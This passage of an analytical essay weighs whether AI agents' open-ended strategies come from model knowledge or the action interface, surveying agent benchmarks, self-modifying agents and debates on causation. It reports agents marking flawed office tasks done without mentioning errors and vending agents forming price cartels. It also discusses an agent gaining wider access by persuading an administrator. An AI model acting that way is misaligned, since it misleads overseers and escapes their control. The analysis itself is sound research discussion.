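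The agent used GPT-4o and answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. GAIA questions often require searching the web or reading several kinds of file, but each has a short, definite answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent some human-written tools, including a web browser, a file reader and a tool for answering questions about images. They then removed parts of the system.

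| Tools supplied by people | Agent writes new functions | Agent keeps them for later tasks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 35.15% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.79% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41.82% |
| No | Yes | No | 21.82% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23.03% |

Letting the agent write new functions added 3.6 points, and letting it keep them added another 3.0. On the 165-question test set, these gains amount to only six and five more correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues could not afford repeated runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

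The supplied tools made a much larger difference. An agent with a fixed set of good tools answered 35.15% of the questions. An agent with a more open interface, which could write any Python function but had no supplied tools, answered at most 23.03%. The image tool may have given the first agent an ability the second couldn't easily program for itself, but a Python program can fetch a web page or open most files. For those tasks, the supplied tools mainly saved the model from having to work out a method.

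Sometimes, though, the fixed tools were not enough. Nguyen and colleagues examined the questions that the full system answered correctly and the fixed-tool agent did not, and sorted the failures using reports on each written by OpenAI's o1-preview. About 62% of the failures came from inadequate tools, including 12 cases in which the agent lacked a tool it needed. In one, the answer depended on the colours of cells in an Excel spreadsheet. The fixed-tool agent couldn't see the colours because the supplied file reader converts documents to a simple text format, but a short Python program can read them.

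The spreadsheet is a clear case in which an open interface did more than save steps, because Python gave the agent a way to obtain the information. The fixed-tool agent could still have typed the correct answer by luck, so the answer was already in its reachable set. On a test that scores only a text answer, a wider interface can help only by supplying information or computation.

### The same calls in two formats

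CodeAct changed both how a model wrote a call and how many calls it could combine in one action. A later paper, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to changing only the format. It compared JSON calls with Python scripts on 309 items from BFCL v4, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. It tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026.

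None of the functions carried out its task. For example, a function for calculating a circle's circumference, when called with a radius of 7, returned the radius instead of the circumference. In both conditions, a call was correct if it named the right function and arguments. Scripts therefore could not help the models achieve more in the world, and any difference came from how reliably each model wrote the calls.

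Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%. The other three lost about 20 to 27 points, with GPT-4o falling from 81.9% to 55.0%. Because of these losses, the average over all 14 models fell slightly, from 78.6% to 77.0%.

Much of the loss came from a formatting fault. Where a script needed a new line, the three models wrote a backslash followed by the letter n, which Python rejected, even though the prompt specified real line breaks. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are among the oldest models they tested. But age does not fully explain it, because the third model, GPT-5.4-mini, came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which did not make the mistake. A model can know which function to call and still fail because it gives a low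 probability to a correctly written program.

The gains are less certain than the count of 11 makes them seem. One of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the same in both formats. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly four or five points either way, and the intervals for the two formats overlap for every model that improved except GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, especially since both formats used the same questions, but Patel and colleagues say that no single model's result should count as statistically significant by itself.

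A further test shows that a format can limit a single action without limiting what an agent can eventually do. Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls in one response. With JSON, it made up to 70 calls without error, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a script, it still succeeded at 100, because a loop over 100 items takes no more code than a loop over ten. The limit applies only to a single response, since an agent that could respond again could send the missing calls in a second batch. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in either format, so JSON itself doesn't impose this limit.

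Scripts also did 18.8 points better on chains of 12 or more calls, in which each call depends on the one before. But the functions didn't return real results, so the model had to calculate the intermediate values itself. For example, it might work out the circumference of a circle in Python and use that number as the side of a square. It couldn't do this with a courier's current price, which it would have to get from the tool.

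### When both interfaces can already run code

If an agent can already run code, changing its other tools may affect only its costs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* with two commercial programming agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent worked with three sets of tools. The default set included a shell and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The second set kept the shell but removed the editing tools. The third had a single tool, which ran Python and shell commands.

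Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times with each of three sets of tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between the sets, and none of the main differences was statistically significant. All nine attempts had the same result on 74% to 95% of the tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task.

We would expect this if the reachable set stayed the same. An agent with a shell doesn't need a separate editing tool to alter a file, because a command or a Python script can make the same change. But the single tool made computing tasks 24.6% cheaper for Claude Code and software repairs 19.9% cheaper for Codex. Claude Code's repairs cost 14.4% more with it, although that difference was not statistically significant. Writing a script for each edit required more text than calling the editing tool.

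An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. Yang and colleagues note that in 2024, SWE-agent's specialised commands beat a plain shell by 10.7 points on a software-repair benchmark. But mini-SWE-agent, a later harness of about 100 lines with only a shell, has solved more than 74% of a human-checked version of the same benchmark. The two results come from different models and versions of the test. The shell always permitted those repairs, so the results would be consistent if newer models can do with ordinary commands what older models could do only with specialised ones.

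The result is similar for office work, where the two interfaces differ more. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks that require editing Excel, Word or PowerPoint files. In the browser condition, the agent saw only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing in the web versions of these programs. In the code condition, it had the files and could run code on them. A program checked the saved files item by item, so identical files earned the same score under either interface.

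GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% through the browser. With code, the top models scored two or three points higher. Cost again differed the most. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 through the browser and $0.087 with code. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 through the browser and $0.94 with code.

The browser condition had 17 tools, while the code condition had only three: one to run code, one to display an image and one to end the task. The code condition was still at least as flexible because its code tool accepted a program.

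Better information may explain most of the remaining difference in scores, because code can read the exact value stored in a spreadsheet cell. In the browser, five of the models lost points mainly by misreading values on the screen, and none of the five lost points through mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Agents also rarely noticed these errors. In 349 of 400 completed attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

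The best browser scores were already 98%, so this test could not have shown a large benefit from code. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder in various ways, but none produced fair tasks that separated the leading models by their skill with a browser. On longer banking tasks, using code cost about 80% less than using the browser for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

Cost can still determine which strategies an agent can realistically use. With a budget of $1 per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 could complete a typical office task with code but would run out of money partway through the same task in the browser. Since both methods can produce the finished file given enough money, code enlarges the effective strategy set but not the reachable set.

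### The ARC-AGI-3 gap

A much larger gap appeared in a test where the available actions stayed the same. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from ARC Prize, which creates tests of general reasoning. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Scores compare how many actions the player takes with how many people needed, so repeating an experiment lowers the score.

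In these games, a player can press one of four direction keys, use a general action key, select a cell on a 64-by-64 grid, undo a move or restart a level, and many games accept only some of these actions. Somebody could list every option, including all 4,096 cells, so the interface is a closed menu.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for models from every company, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. These scores come from different reasoning settings, so the table also compares the harnesses at the same setting.

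| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness made two changes to the model's memory but added no game actions or code interpreter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the changes in detail.

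1. **Retained reasoning.** A model reasons privately before choosing a move. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. The second harness kept it for later turns.
2. **Compaction.** When the conversation became too long, the standard harness deleted the oldest messages. The second harness replaced earlier material with a summary and continued from there.

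With the standard harness, a model might work out that a certain control rotates an object, then have to interpret the game again on the next turn unless its notes included that fact. With the second harness, it could build on its earlier conclusions. OpenAI first found the effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both changes. OpenAI did not report the effect of each change separately.

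The 37-point gap comes from knowledge the model gained during the game and either kept or lost. In the search formula, remembering what a control does raises the probability of choosing the right move later. The gap doesn't come from pretraining, because the same trained model played with both harnesses. It also isn't evidence that open-endedness comes from the action interface. Memory could be counted as part of the interface, since the harness stores it outside the model, but keeping old reasoning gives the model no new way to affect the game, and every winning sequence of moves was already available.

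OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran both versions and now reports both kinds of result. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the second harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The reasoning setting mattered more with the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the second, where they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

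Some other harnesses give the model an interpreter. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes one that keeps a log of the game and lets the model write Python. In one example, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its recorded moves in the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had inferred wrongly. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in this harness, the model wrote separate programs to solve a maze, handle combat and predict the movement of guards.

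These programs affect the game only through the same few moves. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the agent has a shell, files and Python, but it submits every move through a fixed game program. Code lets a model test its ideas without using up moves, which may help smaller models in particular. According to ARC Prize (2026), a small open model that played by writing Python won first prize in a mid-2026 round for openly published entries. But GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% shows that a strong model with a good memory doesn't need an interpreter to play these games well.

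### A model that rewrites its own tools

The agents in DynaSaur and PRO-LONG wrote new functions while they worked on tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the agent's own code rewritten. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

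The language model stays frozen, meaning that its trained parameters don't change. Only the surrounding code does, including the tools and the instructions for using them. The process works as follows:

1. Start an archive containing one simple agent, which has a shell and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files.
2. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those that have scored well and have produced few working descendants.
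3. Have the model read records of the agent's attempts at the tasks and propose an improvement.
4. Have the agent make that change to its own code.
5. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, while the original had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best one.

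Better tools account for only part of the improvement, since making several attempts also uses more computation. The process probably did more than find quirks of one benchmark, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not used during its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and evolved agents with different language models, which provides a second measure of how model and interface interact.

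| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |

The evolved agent's code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 30.5 points more than o3-mini's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4 points lower than o3-mini with the original code but 26.5 points higher with the evolved code. Testing only the original agent would not have revealed this advantage. This is stronger evidence of an interaction than the CodeAct comparison, because neither model started at zero. However, the code had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, so it may have suited Claude 3.7 Sonnet for reasons other than general ability.

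Knowledge also made the search practical. AutoML-Zero's blind search could test about 10¹³ programs in five days, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine created only 80 agents in a run that took about two weeks. So few were enough because a pretrained model read the records of failures and proposed sensible changes. Zhang and colleagues found that progress slowed after the early rounds when the original agent modified all the others. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest agent, because one bad change then made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two whose scores had temporarily dropped.

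The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how knowledge can extend an interface, but only in a limited sense. The original agent could already replace one line of a file with a shell command. The evolved editing tool made that action easier to specify correctly, so the model was more likely to succeed with it. As in the example of saving the courier command under a two-character name, the reachable set stayed the same.

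Later systems vary the same idea. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of in a separate series of rounds, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores whole lineages of agents to guide its search.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind could in principle retrain its own language model, but their system did not. It ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, with limited network access, and it could not change the procedure that selected agents from the archive.

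## Arguments for each answer, and what "source" could mean

Researchers have made AI agents more successful by changing the model and by changing the action interface. These results don't settle where open-endedness comes from, because people who accept them all can still disagree about when an agent "has" a strategy or what makes something a "source". Writing out the main arguments as premises makes those disagreements easier to find.

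### The interface argument

1. A strategy is available to an agent only if some sequence of its actions would carry it out.
2. A closed menu limits those sequences and what they can achieve.
3. General tools, such as a shell with a network connection, remove that limit.
4. Therefore the action interface is the source of open-ended strategies.

The first premise is hard to deny. It holds even for the ten-button model, which can think of hiring a courier but has no button for doing so, because an idea the model cannot carry out isn't a course of action that could bring about the goal. If a person reads the model's plan and books the courier, the plan has worked through that person, who is then part of the model's action interface. But a strategy can be "available" in this sense even if the agent is very unlikely to use it.

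Closed menus can permit more than their designers expect, which is a reason to doubt the second premise. The simulated robot arm that could no longer open its gripper forced it open by striking a box. A defender can answer that the arm's permitted movements always allowed this, so the limit was real and the researchers had only misjudged where it lay. That seems right, but then a short list of options doesn't prove that an agent can do little.

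The third premise is false if "general" means only Turing-complete, since Tierra's creatures could express any computation but affected almost nothing outside their own world. The argument works only if the tools can also change things outside the system the agent runs in. Money, permissions and physics still limit an agent with such tools, but nobody can list all the strategies that remain available to it.

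Even with these corrections, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that open-ended strategies require an open interface. Such strategies also require electricity, which nobody would call their source. An evolving population of programs with shell access satisfies every premise, yet it would almost never discover the strategy of using a courier. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain how an agent with a wide interface could find good strategies that nobody taught it.

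The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) offer such an explanation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They want agents to act over months or years and to receive "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. An expert who judges untested advice will reject good strategies that they don't appreciate.

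They illustrate the limits of human data by imagining agents trained on the reasoning of earlier periods. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. An agent that cannot do the same, they write, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They note that a language model can act as a universal computer by adding text to its own input, but that this doesn't connect it to the outside world.

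A well-known textbook definition of autonomy supports the same answer. In a passage that Chan and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning.

But an agent can learn a great deal from experience through a narrow interface. AlphaZero, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, could make only legal moves, yet it discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier agents of this kind did not get from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. Human data offered a way to do that, and the agents they now recommend would build on it.

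Their example from mathematics also combines the two. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total, but they may have mattered more than that share suggests, because without them the system might have taken far longer to produce its first useful proof, or never have produced one. Silver and Sutton make a strong case that action and feedback can take an agent beyond its initial knowledge, but they don't show that an open interface would be enough for an agent that started with no knowledge.

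### The knowledge argument

1. An agent has a strategy, in the sense that matters, only if it has a realistic chance of finding it.
2. Without knowledge of the world, an agent finds almost no strategies for real-world goals.
3. Pretraining makes strategies easy to find in many domains at once.
4. Therefore the model's knowledge is the source of open-ended strategies.

Someone responsible for security has good reason to resist the first premise. A strategy that an agent finds once in a million attempts still matters if the agent makes ten million, and a malicious user can simply tell an agent what to do. A defender of the premise can reply that more attempts mean a larger search budget, and that the user has supplied the missing knowledge. This saves the premise, but "realistic" then has no definite meaning unless someone specifies the search budget and who else can contribute knowledge.

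The best evidence against the second premise comes from blind searches that surprised their designers, such as the one that produced a radio from ten transistors. But a blind search is much less likely to succeed at a task like delivering a form, which takes many steps and offers no reward along the way. Evolution on Earth eventually produced human minds, so the premise can only be about what an agent can find with an ordinary amount of search, not what is possible in principle.

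Silver and Sutton's criticism of human data applies to the third premise. If pretraining teaches a model only what people have written, its strategies might be numerous but confined to familiar ideas. However, a set can be infinite and still leave many things out, as the even numbers do. A model that combines familiar ideas about couriers, scans and colleagues to suit a new situation can produce strategies that nobody has listed, even if it never invents anything as unfamiliar as the air conditioner was in the eleventh century. Pretraining also improves reasoning, which is a harder problem for the premise because few experiments separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning. A model with much of its knowledge removed, like Karpathy's "cognitive core", would be a good test.

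The ten-button model is a problem for the conclusion because it has the knowledge but can't deliver the form. A defender can say that the model lacks only an email account, but the same reasoning supports the other side. Attaching a pretrained model to a shell that random programs had been using would produce new strategies without any change to the shell, so either factor looks like the source if the other is already present.

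### The joint argument

1. With a closed menu, more knowledge adds few new kinds of strategy.
2. With little knowledge, a more open interface adds few strategies that the agent can find.
3. With both, an agent can find indefinitely many.
4. When two causes produce a result only together, neither has a share of it.
5. Therefore it is a mistake to ask which factor is the source, or how much each contributes.

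AlphaGo's Move 37 is a weak objection to the first premise. It was a new way to win at Go, but it was still a stone placed on a board, which was already an option in AlphaGo's closed menu. A more serious objection is that a knowledgeable agent might use a limited interface to obtain a better one, for example by persuading an administrator to give it a browser. But the agent would need some way to message the administrator, and a menu that lets an agent compose messages isn't closed.

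Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites pose a similar challenge to the second premise, because they arose without any knowledge. But the premise allows for a few such discoveries.

Knowledge and an open interface may not be enough even together, because an agent may also need memory, time, money and a way to recognise progress. An agent with no memory of its earlier attempts might keep returning to the same strategy. The third premise should therefore say "with both, and adequate support". This change doesn't support either of the simpler arguments, because adding more necessary causes makes it even harder to attribute open-endedness to just one.

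The most controversial claim is that an effect can't be divided into shares among its joint causes. Some effects can be divided this way when measured on a different scale. A rectangle's area is its width times its height, so it makes no sense to ask how many square metres come from the width. But the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the width and height, so each adds a separate term. Searches can work the same way. In the courier example, the model's prior saved 123 bits, which is a definite contribution to finding that one command.

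This doesn't work for the four systems in the opening example, because three of them can do almost none of what the fourth can, and zero has no logarithm. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a varied set of errands if it has both a pretrained model and a shell, and zero otherwise. Whichever it gets first adds nothing, and the second adds 100. The Shapley value, a fair-division rule, averages over both orders and assigns 50 to each. But it would assign equal shares to any two causes that achieve nothing separately, so the equal split isn't evidence about knowledge or interfaces in particular.

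### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Biologists have argued about this problem for decades because genes and environment also act together. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show how much each man contributed. It makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

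Scientists often try to avoid this difficulty by asking about differences within a population. They use the analysis of variance, which divides an individual's difference from the average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Here Y is the individual's score, such as height, and μ is the population average. G is the average score of individuals with the same genes, and E is the average score of individuals in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part not explained by adding the separate effects of genes and environment. e covers measurement error and chance.

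Lewontin objects that this answers a different question. The averages depend on which genes and environments are common in the population, so the result describes that population at that time, not how the causes work in general. The example of imaginary agents that score 100 with both factors and zero otherwise shows how much the result depends on the population. The table assumes that having a pretrained model and having a shell are statistically independent.

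| Population of agents | Variance due to knowledge | Variance due to interface | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pretrained, half with a shell | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half pretrained, 90% with a shell | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% pretrained, half with a shell | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Half pretrained, all with a shell | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Knowledge and the shell work the same way in every row. A researcher who studied only the last population would find that knowledge explained all the variance, but would be wrong to dismiss the shells, because removing them would reduce every score to zero. Lewontin gives a biological version of this mistake. Inherited genes might explain all the variation in a trait, and a simple change of environment could still alter it completely, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism.

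Removing one source of variation can increase the total variance. In the population where half the agents are pretrained and half have shells, the variance of the scores is 1,875. If every agent had a shell, the interface would no longer vary, but the variance of the scores would rise to 2,500 because every pretrained agent would show the benefit of pretraining. Lewontin criticised the psychologist Arthur Jensen for assuming that the genetic variance is what would remain if the environment were constant.

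Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction" instead, a record of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. In one set of fruit-fly experiments, the genotype whose larvae survived best at one temperature often did worse than others at another. Agents show similar reversals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than o3-mini with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original code and much better with its evolved code. To understand such cases, researchers have to test combinations of model and interface and report each result.

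The exception is when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects of genotype and environment then add, and the division no longer depends on the population. For agents, this would mean that a better interface helped every model equally, but it didn't in the CodeAct experiment.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a related distinction in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988) between how much a cause contributed to an effect and whether it made a difference. Both questions have answers when gravity and an electrical force act on the same particle. Each force would produce a certain acceleration by itself, and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two. But genes without an environment don't produce part of a plant, so the contributions of genes and environment can't be added in this way. We can still ask what difference more fertiliser would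 make.

Sober's distinction weakens the last step of the joint argument. Even if it is a mistake to ask how much of an agent's open-endedness comes from its shell, developers can still ask what would happen if they removed the shell or replaced the model with a weaker one. These questions have answers, and they are the ones that matter for many practical purposes.

### The cause that actually differs

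Asking about differences can also justify singling out one cause. John Stuart Mill wondered what, apart from people's interests, could make one factor "the" cause of an event and the others only background conditions. *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007) proposes an answer for biology, where researchers often treat genes as causes and the rest of the cell as background, even though an organism needs both.

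His answer depends on which factors actually vary. In classic experiments on the eye colour of fruit flies, many things could have changed the colour, including the availability of certain proteins. But in the flies the researchers studied, only one gene varied in a way that affected eye colour, and its variation fully explained the differences. Waters calls such a factor the actual difference maker. On his view, once we specify a population and a difference to explain, it is a matter of fact which factor made that difference.

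The same test gives clear answers for agents, but they depend on which agents are compared. Knowledge makes the difference among systems that all have shells if some have pretrained models and others have random programs. The interface makes the difference if the systems are copies of one model, some with shells and some with ten buttons. If both vary, as they do between the chess engine and the model with the shell, there can be more than one actual difference maker.

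Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that choosing the population limits which causes can qualify, as well as specifying the effect. The protein could not be the actual difference maker in the fruit-fly experiments because the researchers had chosen flies that all had it. That choice reflected their interests, so Northcott concludes that Waters hasn't found a purely objective reason to favour the gene.

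This objection is convincing. Someone who compares only agents with shells has already excluded the interface as an answer. But the choice of comparison doesn't have to be arbitrary, since a practical or historical question often determines it. A company deciding whether to give its chatbot a browser already has the model, so it needs to know what difference the browser would make. A historian might instead ask why agents with a keyboard and mouse achieved so little in the years of *World of Bits* and so much later. The interface was similar in both periods, but the models' knowledge was very different. Yao's emphasis on priors is based on this second comparison.

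### Whether one factor can supply the other

Even if open-endedness requires both knowledge and a wide action interface, one may be a better starting point. A system with knowledge but a narrow interface might gain a wider interface more easily than a system with a wide interface but no knowledge could gain knowledge.

To illustrate this asymmetry, suppose that a language model and a system that types at random can both send email, and that an administrator will grant web access to anyone who asks politely. The language model can write "Please could I have access to a web browser?" on its first attempt. The random typist would produce those 44 characters about once in 10⁸⁷ tries. Unlike the random typist, the language model could also learn from what it read once connected.

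But the comparison isn't quite fair, because it gives the knowledgeable system a useful channel and gives the ignorant system no way to learn. Without a suitable channel, knowledge doesn't widen an interface at all. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model's absolute capabilities may increase a great deal while it trains on a fixed collection of text, but all it can do is output predictions for the text in front of it, and what it could go on to obtain stays similarly limited. Even if it learned everything people have written about administrators and browsers, nobody would be reading its requests.

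An ignorant system with a good learning algorithm, however, can gain a lot of knowledge from its actions, as AlphaZero did in board games. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. But a dog starts with a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution, so it isn't ignorant in the same way as a random program. AlphaZero had the advantage of a simulator and a clear result at the end of each game. Learning to deliver forms would take much longer if each attempt required a real courier, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from physical experience can't go faster than events in the world.

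A knowledgeable system therefore needs a channel to a helpful or exploitable receiver, while an ignorant one needs a way to learn and enough feedback. For current systems, the channel is probably easier to get in most cases. Many language models can already write to people or software that could give them more access, and one sentence or password may be enough. Learning about the world from nothing would take an enormous number of attempts. The difference in difficulty could shrink if learning from experience became much more efficient.

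Developers can disconnect a shell in seconds, but removing knowledge from a trained model is much harder. Limiting the interface may therefore be the more practical way to control an agent, even if knowledge is the better starting point for the agent itself. This fits Sharkey and colleagues' recommendation that auditors examine any proposal to expand an AI system's affordances.

### Whether language-model agents are a break in kind

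The three arguments divide older algorithms from language-model agents in different ways. If the interface is the source, the important change came when programs first got general tools that could affect things outside them. A program with little knowledge that can type into a networked shell would then belong with the newer agents, while a language model limited to ten buttons would belong with the older algorithms. Pretrained models would be better at using a kind of agency that already existed.

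If knowledge is the source, the ten-button model is already open-ended. The break from earlier agents would have come with broad pretraining, but it would be hard to date because models gained knowledge gradually, and there may be no point at which they first had enough.

According to the joint argument, the break between narrow and open-ended agents comes where an agent has both the action interface and the knowledge. This can also explain why a gradual improvement might look sudden. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes. The whole plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time at p = 0.5 and about 35% of the time at p = 0.9. An observer who saw only completed plans might conclude that a new ability had appeared, although the agent had only become more reliable at each step. Giving the same agent a shell could strengthen that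 impression, because it would make many more such plans possible at once.

The interface is the better candidate for a sharp boundary. Adding one free-text field that people read can turn a list of complete options into an interface whose uses nobody could list. Knowledge has no equivalent threshold, but it determines how much an agent gains from an open interface. A random program and a language model both have an open interface when they receive a shell, but only the language model starts using it to do useful tasks. A sharp boundary between interfaces is compatible with Chan and colleagues' view that agency is a matter of degree, because an agent can have an open interface and still rank low on long-term planning or goal-directedness.

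### One ladder or several scales

Proposals for grading AI agents also reflect a position on this question, usually an unstated one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems that use machine-learned models on five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, a "router" chooses between branches of a program, a tool-calling model selects a function and its arguments, and a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue. They call a model at the highest level, which creates and runs new code, a fully autonomous agent.

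They order the levels by how much control developers keep. At the first four levels, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code could cause security breaches that developers hadn't foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in ceding all human control, and they argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints.

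This ladder mostly measures the action interface. If it also covered programs without a learned model, the evolving population with files and a network connection would be at the top, even though it could not find a courier. The vending agents that formed price cartels by email would be one level lower, because they acted through functions supplied by people. The ladder's short description of the top level would also include a model that writes code in a sealed interpreter, where it can affect almost nothing. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" may exclude that case, but then the constraints matter more than whether the agent writes code.

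The ladder is still useful for working out what an agent might be able to do in the worst case. A developer who can't predict which programs an agent will write has to consider everything the agent could do, and knowing that it is probably incompetent isn't much protection. But the ladder is an incomplete guide to how varied an agent's strategies are likely to be, because it leaves out the agent's knowledge, which matters about as much as its interface.

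In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents on four separate scales, each from 0 to 5, and score four systems as examples. Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, with more weight given to environments that matter more to people. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which the agent works well.

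| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles can't be reduced to a single scale. The Waymo car acts more independently than Claude and has more direct effects on the physical world, but it can't do much except drive. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude but far less generality. An agent needs both efficacy and generality to have open-ended strategies, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

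Efficacy depends heavily on the interface. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could contain the same model. They expect one model's profile to vary greatly with its tools and surroundings. Generality depends more on what the model has learned. But the scales don't completely separate the interface from knowledge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that access to outside information can raise goal complexity by letting the agent update what it learned in training.

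Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rule for scoring efficacy also shows how difficult it is to combine two causes in one number. The rule considers how much an agent can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. For agents that can act at all, moving up one step on either factor adds one point, whatever the other factor is. Lewontin treats this additive pattern as a special case. But the two factors interact when an agent can only observe, because it then scores zero in every environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as initial guidance and expect to adjust the weights.

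The example profiles also can't show what tools added, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ in both model and tools. A profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools could be compared with the existing one to see what tools added. A profile of a much weaker model with Claude's tools would help show how much the tools' effect depends on the model using them.
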